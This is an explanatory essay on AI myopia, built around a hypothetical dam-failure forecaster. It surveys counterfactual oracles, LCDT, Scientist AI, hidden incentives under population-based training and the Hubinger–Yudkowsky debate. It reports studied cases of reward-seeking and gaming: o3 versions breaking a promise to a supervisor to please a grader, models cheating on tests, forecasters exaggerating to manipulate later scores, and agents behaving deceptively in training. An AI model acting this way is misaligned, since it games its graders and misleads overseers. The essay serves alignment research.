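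These scores are meant to make a forecaster honest, which is different from making it ignore what its forecasts cause. A forecaster graded on (p − v₁)(p − v₂) still has to consider how reviewers will react to find the number that stays accurate after they read it. Its reward still depends on the effects of its forecasts, and the trainer relies on having designed that reward well.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

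Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, whose score excludes the consequences of its answers. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that some answer it could give would persuade people to release it.

1. The oracle gives its answer o to a question about some quantity F.
2. With a small probability, an erasure happens. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits until it can measure F, scores the answer with a proper score S(F, o), and gives the oracle that score as its reward.
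3. Otherwise the oracle receives 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

If I_E is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

The oracle's best answer is the expected value of F given that the answer is erased. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it can't influence F. When people do read the answer, the reward is 0 whatever they do next, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading them.

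For the dam, the trainer could hide a random 5% of forecasts from the reviewer and count only the penalties on those. A quarter of reviewers who haven't seen a forecast say yes. The expected penalty is then 0.05 × 0.1875, or about 0.009, for reporting 0.25, and 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.013, for reporting 0. Reporting 0, which exploits the verdict of a reviewer who sees the forecast, is now the worse answer. However, the other 95% of forecasts provide no training signal.

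The resulting forecast describes a world in which nobody read it. In the dam example, publication raises the chance of repairs from 60% to 80%. A counterfactual oracle scored on the event itself would report a 0.25 chance of failure, but the actual chance after publication would be 0.15. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but stayed well above zero on published ones.

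That may be the right kind of error for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about risks, we want predictions that prove false because we acted on them. The dam's owner needs to know what will happen if nobody intervenes, but a depositor deciding whether to leave money in a bank would rather know what will happen now that everyone has read the forecast.

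The design also restricts what people can ask, because the automatic system has to be able to score the answer and resist manipulation. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. And if the trainer waits for the event, an erased forecast must be withheld from the town below the dam for up to thirty years. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by simulating them in the world model that the system uses for planning, but the designer then has to be able to specify that model.

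Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can give only answers from a short list that its designers consider safe. A forecaster that reports whole percentages would have only 101 possible answers. Such a short list makes it hard to hide a persuasive message in an answer, but people read the answer before it is scored, so the answer can still be self-fulfilling.

### Cutting the link to other agents

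The other approach changes how the system decides, not how it is scored. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Hubinger proposed lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT. Ordinary causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects. To find that action, an agent can draw a diagram with arrows from its decision to everything the decision influences, and add up the results.

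An LCDT agent draws the same diagram, then removes the last arrow on each path from its decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. It replaces each missing influence with a fixed expectation, based on a prior over what it will do, and chooses the best action in the altered diagram. It removes these arrows only when choosing, so it can otherwise keep an accurate picture of how people react to it.

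In the open verdict, the forecast affects the penalty directly, through the p in (p − v)², and indirectly, through the reviewer. LCDT cuts the arrow from the forecast to the reviewer's decision and keeps the direct arrow to the penalty. If the forecaster expects to report 0.25, it estimates the reviewer's chance of saying yes at 0.25 and reports that. If its prior over its own reports averages 0.50, it estimates the chance at 0.40 and reports that instead. The forecast is accurate only if the prior matches the forecaster's behaviour. The post says that the prior makes no difference in its own test problems, but could matter when an agent and someone it influences both affect the same result, as they do here.

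With the linked questions, LCDT cuts the arrow from Monday's published forecast to the second owner's decision to release an inspection report, so the forecaster sees no benefit in exaggerating and reports 0.25. In a similar test problem from the post, an agent earns a reward for copying a person in each of several rounds, but can make the last round predictable by getting all the earlier ones wrong. An agent following ordinary causal decision theory would get the earlier rounds wrong on purpose, while an LCDT agent copies the person every time.

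The cuts rule out much useful work that consists of influencing people. An LCDT agent can't ask someone to open a door, since it assumes that asking won't affect what they do. If a reviewer gave each forecast a mark out of ten, an LCDT forecaster would expect the same mark for any number and would have no reason to prefer a good one. Shimi and Hubinger therefore suggest using such agents mainly to simulate people or other systems. Their proposal also depends on labelling the agents in the diagram correctly. If the forecaster models the reviewer as nerve cells, none of which is an agent, it has nothing to cut.

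LCDT ignores effects that pass through agents and counts all others, so it isn't fully consequence-blind, although *How LLMs are and are not myopic* links the two. Suppose the trainer waits for the event before scoring the forecast, and a machine permanently opens the dam's spillway if the forecast exceeds 0.30, which lowers the chance of failure from 25% to 5%. The expected penalty is 0.1875 for reporting 0.25 and about 0.115 for reporting 0.31, so the LCDT forecaster exaggerates the risk to open the spillway and affects the dam for thirty years. If an employee had to open the spillway, the forecaster would ignore that effect.

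One reader objected to calling this myopia, since the system still plans for its future impact, except its impact on other agents. The reply suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" and explained that the aim was a system just myopic enough not to deceive anyone, but able to plan ahead where useful. The reader thought these names were better but still found "myopia" basically misleading. The spillway example supports the objection, because a trainer who heard that the forecaster was myopic would not expect it to choose its number to affect the dam in 2056.

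Another reader, who had worked on counterfactual planning, compared LCDT with the counterfactual oracle. Both break the causal chain that runs from an answer through its readers to the score. The oracle's designers break the first link, between the answer and anyone who might read it, while LCDT breaks the last link, which leads into the human decision. Breaking the first link avoids the need to identify the agents further along the chain, which was difficult for LCDT.

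### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most developed recent proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An early account, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), borrows from the counterfactual oracle. Users can ask how likely an event is, assuming that the answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. The paper warns that if this assumption flatly contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and the system might give any number.

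In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require training to ignore the effects of the predictor's answers. The predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by updating some initial probabilities on evidence. They call training consequence-invariant if its objective and updates depend only on a fixed dataset and those initial probabilities. The predictor's published answers never feed back into training, and developers don't choose between versions based on what happened after people used them.

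Archived answers meet this condition, and so do sealed verdicts that the trainer collected in advance. Linked questions don't, because the published forecasts shape the later questions. The open verdict doesn't either, even for the forecaster that ignored its influence and settled at 0.25, because the trainer refitted that forecaster to reactions to its own forecasts. Consequence-invariance is therefore stricter than a stop-gradient, because it excludes the feedback that made the newspaper's AI drift towards predicting a bank run.

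The predictor may still forecast its own effects, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to predict what will happen if people see its answers. Before the system releases an answer, a separate program queries the predictor for how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold. The complete system thus selects its outputs by their consequences, using code that people can inspect, while the predictor itself is meant to have no preference. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the design as removing the predictor's incentive to manipulate people, but still recommends independent verification and operational controls.

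A second condition deals with imitation, because a model that learns to continue text written by people may take on the aims expressed in it. Scientist AI's training data would therefore record most text as claims that somebody made. The model would treat "the owner wrote that the dam is safe" as a fact to explain, and "the dam is safe" as a hypothesis with a probability. Bengio and colleagues state what this conversion must achieve but don't supply a finished method for it.

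Their safety argument is probabilistic. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and that consequence-invariant training contains no signal favouring them. They prove that under these assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it depends on the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare.

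Keeping the dataset independent of the predictor may become harder with each new version. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that consequence-blindness partly breaks down when models train on text that other models wrote or influenced. If a developer retrains the dam forecaster every year on the latest news, some of that news will report repairs that last year's forecast prompted.

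## Can a forecaster scored only today still act for the sake of the future?

With the linked questions, reporting 0.45 instead of 0.25 makes the forecaster's score 0.04 worse today and 0.10 better tomorrow. If the trainer adjusts the forecaster using only today's score, we expect training to remove the exaggeration, because it worsens the only score that training uses. The exaggeration could still persist if some other part of the training procedure favours it, or if the forecaster wants only today's reward but still reasons its way to exaggerating.

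### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the first problem with two small tests in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs, as when a published forecast changes the next day's question. In their terms, an incentive is present if acting on it would improve the system's performance, and hidden if the system wouldn't learn to act on it even with ample training. The dam forecaster has no incentive to exaggerate on archived questions but does have one on linked questions, and a trainer who scores each answer separately is relying on that incentive to stay hidden.

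In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has zero variance at the next step, so the learner can predict it perfectly. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. This lowers the total error over the long run if that variance is above 0.25.

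In the second test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on whether it cooperates or defects now and on what it did in the round before.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last round, defecting increases its current reward by 1/2. But cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperating is like exaggerating on linked questions. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent learned from its current reward alone. It passes the test if it defects.

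Ordinary training passed both tests. The learners almost never gave up current reward for later reward.

### Selection and correlation

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still adjusted using only its current score. But with large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often cooperated, and the predictors sacrificed accuracy on one number to make the other easier to predict.

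Suppose a trainer runs twenty copies of the dam forecaster, each with its own series of linked questions, and adjusts each copy daily using that day's penalty. By chance, some copies exaggerate more than others. A copy that always exaggerates has an average penalty about 0.06 lower than one that never does, so if the trainer keeps the copies with the lowest monthly averages, those will be the ones that exaggerate. A company makes the same kind of selection when it tries two versions of a forecaster for three months and keeps the one with the lower penalty.

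One explanation for the results is that selection covers a longer period than the step-by-step adjustment does. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer layer of reinforcement learning that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as this explanation predicts.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared the learners after every step. The researchers' other explanation is that an agent's current choice is correlated with its previous one. Policies usually change slowly, so an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, and that earlier choice raises its current reward.

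In their example, five agents all cooperate and so receive 0. If one of them switches to defecting, it gets 1/2, and training replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round the copy gets 1/2, but the original gets −1/2 because its own earlier defection now lowers its reward, so training overwrites the original with the copy. A round later both defectors get −1/2 and the cooperators are ahead again.

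A trainer who compares dam forecasters on a single day's penalties would have the same problem. If forecasters can exaggerate every day, a habitual exaggerator has an expected penalty of 0.1675 on an ordinary day, compared with 0.2275 for an honest forecaster, because yesterday's exaggeration made today's question easier.

Correlation can also mislead a single learner without any selection. Q-learning estimates the reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues ran it with a discount factor of 0 and had the agent act at random 10% of the time. If past cooperation and past defection were equally common whatever the agent did now, its estimates would approach the averages of the table's columns, 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats itself mostly experiences rounds in which its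 past and present moves match, and in those rounds defecting brings −1/2 and cooperating brings 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

The paper's appendix shows that this result is fragile. In a larger set of experiments, 10 of 30 runs failed, and these runs used a special start. The researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of getting −1/2 for defecting after a defection, and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The failures that did occur, however, persisted even in runs of 50,000 steps.

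A dam forecaster could learn the same false lesson from its own records if they contained mostly exaggerated forecasts on easy questions and honest forecasts on hard ones. The remedy is to record what the trainer published the day before. An agent that can see its last move can compare its options within one row of the table, where defecting is always better. Similarly, a forecaster that knows yesterday's published number can see that exaggerating never improves the same day's score.

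These learners were very simple. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, which set the agent's chance of defecting. The experiments show that a training procedure can produce far-sighted behaviour from short-sighted scores, but we can't infer from them how often that happens with language models.

### Moving the learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping. The trainer runs several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner gives up reward now to make the next step easier, another learner gets the benefit.

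In the dam example, a trainer could run twenty forecasters in twenty regions and rotate them daily. A forecaster that exaggerates in one region on Monday raises its own penalty by 0.04, while the forecaster that takes over that region on Tuesday gets an easier question, which lowers its penalty by 0.10. The first forecaster falls behind its competitors, so selection disfavors exaggeration.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of ordinary training. It also prevented every failure of Q-learning in the appendix's experiments. It was less effective in small populations with very frequent comparisons, and ten agents compared after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

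It did not work in a simulation of news recommendation, where a recommender predicts which type of article a user will click on and puts an article at the top of the page. Seeing an article makes users more interested in similar ones, and users who like what they see come back more often. The recommender can therefore raise its accuracy by making its audience more predictable. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster. At low accuracy it caused less change than ordinary training, and more only above about 60% accuracy, perhaps because only fairly good predictors could exploit their influence on users.

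Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think it is unsuitable here because the simulated audiences become less alike over time, so the best recommendation for one may be wrong for another. Rotating dam forecasters could fail for the same reason if reviewers in different regions began to judge dams differently. It could also fail if the regions influenced each other, for example because all the dam owners read the same newspaper.

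Hiding an incentive also doesn't prevent the behaviour it would encourage. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident. A forecaster with no incentive to alarm dam owners can still alarm them with an honest forecast.

### A button that punishes the next agent

Context swapping relies on competition between the learners. But if the twenty forecasters are copies of one another, one might reason that the others will probably exaggerate if it does, and that it will then inherit an easier question. *Open Problems with Myopia* shows how this kind of reasoning could make a system act far-sightedly even if it values only its current reward.

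The post's example is a button that gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. The post aims for agents that reliably press the button, because refraining gives up reward now for more reward later, as deception does. It assumes that the agent wants whatever reward the training environment gives.

One reader asked how an action could affect the next episode's reward, since episodes are supposed to be independent. The reply was that the example breaks this independence on purpose, because this can expose far-sightedness that would otherwise stay hidden. It also compared the button to Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

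An agent that values only the current episode should press. The previous agent has already made its choice, and whatever that was, pressing now adds 1. But suppose the agent expects that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and its own total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and its total is 0. Refraining therefore looks better by 9. This is superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that others who reason alike will choose alike. (The post concludes that such an agent might "press the button", but that is a slip, since its argument is that the agent would refrain.)

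The match between the two agents doesn't have to be perfect. If c is the chance that the predecessor made the same choice, then pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10c, and refraining has −10(1 − c). Refraining looks better when c is above 0.55.

For the dam forecaster on linked questions, exaggerating worsens today's score by 0.04, and today's question is easier by 0.10 if yesterday's forecaster exaggerated. By the same calculation, a superrational forecaster that doesn't know what happened yesterday exaggerates when c is above 0.70. This makes tomorrow's question easier, though the forecaster gives no weight to tomorrow's score. It exaggerates only because it treats its own choice as evidence about yesterday's.

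This forecaster is still per-step myopic. That definition doesn't specify whether a system considers only what its choice causes or also what its choice indicates. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore describes such an agent as having myopic preferences but a non-myopic decision theory.

The disagreement is about what the forecaster should hold fixed while it compares its options. Under causal decision theory it holds the past fixed, so it should press the button and report 0.25. The post notes that this theory already has most of the properties desired in a "dumb" decision theory, including defection against copies of oneself. But an agent may not keep following the theory, because it can foresee that agents with other theories do better in some situations, which gives it a reason to change its own.

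Showing the forecaster yesterday's published number may help here too, because once it knows what happened yesterday, today's choice gives it no further evidence about that. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because under some decision theories the forecaster should follow the best overall policy even when it already knows the relevant facts.

### Uncertainty about one's place in time

In the post's next case, pressing the button still gives the agent +1, but now it gives −10 to every agent in a time step after 1,000. An agent that knows it is in step 5 presses the button, but one that doesn't know its step may be among those that lose 10. If q is its probability of being past step 1,000, the expected reward for pressing is 1 − 10q. This is negative when q is above 10%, so the agent then refrains purely for the sake of its own current reward, whatever it expects other agents to do.

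A second example has two selfish players, Alice and Bob. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets −1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that their moves are swapped before the rewards are worked out. If one cooperates and the other defects, each gets (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on average. Cooperating is then better for Alice whatever Bob does, because it gives her 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects. The post compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing what place they will have in it.

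The post applies this to a system that can't tell whether it is in training or in use. Such a system might behave deceptively because the possible benefit outweighs what it would lose. A dam forecaster trained on archived questions could easily be in this position, since an archived question about a dam in 1995 may read much like a live one about a dam today. The forecaster may not know, as the trainer does, that nothing depends on its answer to an archived question.

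Another example gives an agent two buttons. One ends the environment and gives the agent +1, while the other gives it -1 and gives the previous episode's agent +10. The agent may have reason to press the second button, even though it already exists and would get more reward from the first. It might be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether it should exist at all, in which case helping the predecessor makes its own existence more likely. According to the post, such cases may be rare if they require one agent to simulate another, but a predecessor might be able to predict the choice without a full simulation.

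### What if somebody rescores the forecast later?

The dam forecaster could also be uncertain about which score will count. A trainer who wants a model to learn from distant results could give it a best-guess reward at once and revise that reward as more information comes in. The dam forecaster's trainer would compute a penalty on Tuesday from a reviewer's sealed verdict, then recompute it in 2056 from what happened to the dam. A forecaster that wants a low final penalty has a reason to respond to this plan now, even if it only suspects that the plan exists.

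Suppose 25% of reviewers say the dam will fail, the forecaster itself puts the chance at 10%, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that the trainer will rescore the forecast in 2056. It then minimises

0.8 × (p − 0.25)² + 0.2 × (p − 0.10)²,

leaving out terms that don't depend on p, and reports 0.22. Unlike the button, this has no threshold, and even a small suspicion moves the forecast a little.

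The trainer may welcome this, because 0.22 is closer than 0.25 to the forecaster's own estimate. But the forecaster now also has a stake in the dam's survival. If the trainer rescores the forecast, the penalty will be about 0.05 if the dam has survived and 0.61 if it has failed. Allowing for the 20% chance of rescoring, a failure would raise the forecaster's expected penalty by about 0.11, which is roughly the amount it could avoid by making one linked question easier.

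Whether a real forecaster would respond like this depends on the objective it learned. A later correction is relevant if the objective is to have a low penalty in the trainer's records, but not if the objective is to match the reviewer's verdict. If the trainer never revised a score during training, we can't tell from the scores which objective the forecaster learned.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes two narrower objectives. A system could seek reward on the current training episode or return on the current action, meaning the discounted sum of subsequent rewards that reinforcement learning uses to reinforce that action. For a forecaster with one question per episode and one score per answer, the two objectives are equivalent. In a month-long episode of linked questions with a discount factor of 0, a forecaster seeking episode reward exaggerates, while one seeking return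 on the action reports 0.25. *Fitness-Seekers* expects the motives of real systems to be less clear-cut.

Rescoring in 2056 would matter more to a system that seeks reward beyond its episode. In an essay, Anders finds it unclear whether such a system is more likely in the near future than one that seeks reward within its episode. Anders does expect reinforcement learning to favour the second kind, especially when several agents train together or training continues during use, and considers it the most likely outcome. But a model might start reinforcement learning with longer-term goals and keep them if training does little to select against them. It could also protect those goals by adapting its behaviour to training, which Anders considers moderately likely.

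Training on archived questions doesn't select against a far-sighted forecaster, but training on linked questions does if the trainer scores and adjusts each answer separately. A trainer who wants a short-sighted forecaster therefore has some reason to include linked questions.

A reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* made a similar argument about reward-seeking agents in general. Standard reinforcement learning should teach them to defect against copies of themselves, as long as their training includes such situations. Selecting whole policies, as population-based training does, might restore cooperation. The reader was less confident that training would help with the agents' uncertainty about their situation. Hubinger has argued that rewarding short-sighted behaviour is unlikely to be enough, and that developers will probably need to look at how the model makes decisions.

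### Is the model far-sighted or imitating someone who is?

Some researchers have suggested running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. Krueger and colleagues designed it to compare training methods, each starting with an untrained learner. A language model is already trained, so the tester first has to give it the goal. The tester can describe the game in a prompt, but the result may depend on the wording. Fine-tuning the model on the game with a discount factor of 0 would give stronger evidence. If the model kept cooperating even though each update favoured defecting, the tester would have reason to worry about what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

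Even then, the model might only be imitating the far-sighted people whose writing it learned from. A model asked to forecast as a dam consultant might report 0.45 because worried consultants tend to exaggerate, without giving any weight to its own later scores. To make imitation a less likely explanation, a tester could put the game in an invented language or check whether the behaviour persists across very different prompts. A capable model might also recognise the game from published descriptions and behave as the tester seems to want.

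An early experiment on InstructGPT, a series of fine-tuned language models from OpenAI, shows how hard such tests are to interpret. The prompts told a model to choose with equal probability between two options, labelled A and B, one harmless and the other containing false or abusive text. Three of the four models favoured the letter of the harmless option. This could have been planning, because the letter is neutral and the objectionable text would come later, but the experimenters realised that a myopic model might do the same if it had learned to avoid a letter that appears next to abusive text.

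They proposed comparing prompts where the model must write out the whole option with prompts where the letter is enough. If the model avoided the letter more strongly when the abusive text would follow, planning would be a better explanation. A tester could similarly give the dam forecaster the same question each time and vary only whether the forecast affects tomorrow's question. The tester would also have to make the forecaster believe in that difference without letting it recognise that it is being tested.

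### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for changing such beliefs. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether models pursue the intended task or the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so they changed what a model believed the grader rewarded and measured how its behaviour changed.

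The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers, that described the grader's preferences as established facts. The documents never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them. Stating the preferences in a prompt was unreliable, because models sometimes treated the statement as a trap. The researchers also didn't want to rely on a model's written reasoning, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them.

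If a model learns that its grader likes a certain programming style, it may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. To rule this out, the team always gave a second party the opposite preference. In one copy of the model, the documents described a grader that preferred style f and users who preferred the alternative. In another copy, the preferences were reversed. If R is the share of answers that use style f, the gap is

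R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f).

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader when the two conflict. The team also ran the comparison with the users replaced by either OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users showed a slight average preference for the grader. The researchers attribute this mostly to the model's weak training.

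They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions favoured the grader more strongly. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, which suggests that the later versions hadn't simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

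The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, where the model could finish a programming task only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then using it. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
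|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small early in the run and large later.

Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests followed the grader more. For one of the style choices on short tasks, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in a cheating version of Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, which trained both versions, had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss-120b version had learned to cheat more strongly.

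*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives an example in which the model's beliefs were not altered. A user asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

These results make it harder to assume that a forecaster trained on immediate penalties simply aims to forecast well. It might instead report whatever it expects its grader to reward. For a sealed verdict, it could report the reviewers' opinion even when it has better evidence about the dam. But the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that can vary by type of task, so a model may show it in programming but not in forecasting.

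The results also don't show how far ahead the models look. The late version of o3 might have broken its promise to get the reward on that one task, or to avoid changes to its goals so that it could pursue them later. The researchers say their definition doesn't separate models that want approval for its own sake from models that use it to reach another goal. In these tests, both kinds would do what the grader rewards now.

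To measure a forecaster's time horizon, a tester would have to keep the grader's preferences the same in the documents and change what the forecaster believes about later scores. One copy of the forecaster could learn that publishing a high forecast makes the next day's question easier, and the other that publication has no effect. A forecaster that considers only its answer's effect on today's score would report 0.25 in both cases. If the first copy reported 0.45, it might be giving weight to tomorrow's score, or it might be reasoning superrationally about yesterday's forecaster. The tester could then show it yesterday's published forecast. If it still exaggerated, it would more likely be giving weight to tomorrow's score, although a forecaster that commits to the best overall policy would exaggerate too.

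## Which disagreements depend on how this forecaster is classified?

The table below shows whether the dam forecaster is myopic under each of the four definitions, for each of the five ways of scoring it. It assumes the forecaster is competent and has learned to pursue exactly what its training rewards. Where the way of scoring isn't enough to determine the answer, the cell contains a question about the missing fact.

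| Scoring | Per-step | Per-episode | Cognitive | Consequence-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived answer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sealed verdict | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open verdict | Yes | Yes | No | Does training count the forecast's effect on the reviewer? |
| Linked questions | Does today's forecast get credit for tomorrow's penalty? | Does any credit cross the episode's boundary? | No | Does training count the forecast's effect on later questions? |
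| Waiting for the event | Do we count by decision or by date? | Yes, but the episode lasts until the score arrives | No | Does training count the forecast's effect on the dam? |

If the forecaster has learned some other objective, any yes in the table may be wrong. The cognitive column has the same entry in every row, so a dispute about whether a myopic system thinks ahead doesn't depend on the scoring. Other disputes do depend on it, and some of them disappear once we replace "myopic" with one of the definitions.

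### Can a myopic system do long-range work?

Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) sketches a plan for making advanced AI safe within current machine learning. The first step is to describe a simple class of agents that can do everything we want from powerful AI but never have a reason to deceive us. His best guess for this class was myopic agents, which care only about their next action, not its long-term consequences.

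The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this step contained the real difficulty. He asked how a myopic system would carry out a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The example they settled on was designing a nanosystem, molecular machinery whose effects unfold over hours and days. Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't matter whether the parts inside the AI are short-sighted, just as it doesn't matter that transistors contain no models of the future. In his view, "the actual work and actual problem being solved" is farseeing.

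Hubinger thought that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the term. Hubinger explained it using HCH, an idealised procedure in which a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. A myopic model in his sense would use all its intelligence to produce the action closest to what HCH would do. If HCH would write the design of a nanosystem, the model would too, after as much reasoning about distant consequences as that requires. It would reason this way to match HCH's action, not to bring about a result. This is the goal about outputs that Hubinger had described to Demski two years earlier.

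A participant, TekhneMakre, read Yudkowsky as proposing a conservation law, under which an AI whose plans achieve chosen results far in the future must have reasoned about those results. Yudkowsky endorsed this reading. Hubinger also agreed with the law, but said it didn't address his proposal. Another participant, TurnTrout, later argued for the law using the example of a trip to the shop. If one of two roads may be closed, a plan that always gets you there has to work differently depending on which road is closed, and a pivotal act involves many such complications. Hubinger agreed again, but called the point "orthogonal to myopia as I use the term".

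According to the commenter johnswentworth, the two sides applied the word "myopia" to different things. On this reading, Yudkowsky treats myopia as a property of problems, and a non-myopic problem inherently requires doing things over long time horizons. He would then be claiming that a pivotal act is probably such a problem, and that a myopic solver can't solve a nontrivial problem of this kind. Hubinger accepted the claim about pivotal acts and rejected the claim about solvers.

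The claim about solvers is right if "myopic" means cognitively myopic, and Hubinger had no reason to dispute it in that sense, because the dam forecaster can't compare thirty-year maintenance plans without reasoning thirty years ahead. If the word means per-step myopic, the claim is false as it stands. Suppose the owner asks for the chance of failure under each of a thousand maintenance schedules and adopts the one with the lowest forecast, while the trainer scores each answer the same day against a sealed verdict. The forecaster chooses each answer only to minimize that answer's penalty, but if its forecasts are good, the owner still ends up with a schedule selected for its effects up to 2056. The result is the same if we group the questions into episodes, or if the forecaster ignores how its numbers will influence the owner.

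Part of the dispute is over what "myopic" means. Hubinger uses the word to describe what a system is trying to do, while Yudkowsky, on johnswentworth's reading, uses it to describe what the task demands. Both accept the conservation law, which is about what competent reasoning requires.

They still disagree about what has the foresight and whether that is safe. In the dam example, the forecaster knows what each schedule would lead to, but only the owner wants the dam to stand. With HCH, the thing the model imitates has both the knowledge and the long-range aims. The commenter dxu, arguing from a model of Yudkowsky's views, said that this only relocates the problem, because the imitation either is too short-sighted to reproduce what makes the original useful or reproduces everything, including the dangers. Hubinger replied that we should avoid imitating anything that would deceive us. He added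 that we can't simply run HCH instead because it would be far too inefficient.

In dxu's view, deception and useful planning come from the same kind of reasoning, and any filter that removed one and kept the other would be as complex as the whole alignment problem. Replacing the word "myopic" with a definition doesn't resolve the disagreement over this view.

It also doesn't resolve a worry about copying. Edouard Harris restated the plan using Bob, a clever and trustworthy man whose software copy gets a million subjective years to work out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky answered that nobody will have a faithful enough copy until many years after the world has otherwise ended, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would kill us. Hubinger thought this was a fair objection to straightforward imitation. He wrote that a model that merely behaves like Bob probably has some other objective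 and isn't safe to scale up. His own proposal requires a model whose objective really is imitation, and the remaining steps of his plan are about how to get one.

Carlsmith gives Yudkowsky's objection less weight, because we can often recognise good work that we couldn't have produced. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. An AI proposes plans and next steps, and cares only about the reward you give it immediately after each proposal. If you can tell which steps are good, and the AI can't seize control of its reward, its best strategy is to propose steps that will earn you the money. The AI then applies superhuman optimisation to a goal a year away in order to get immediate rewards.

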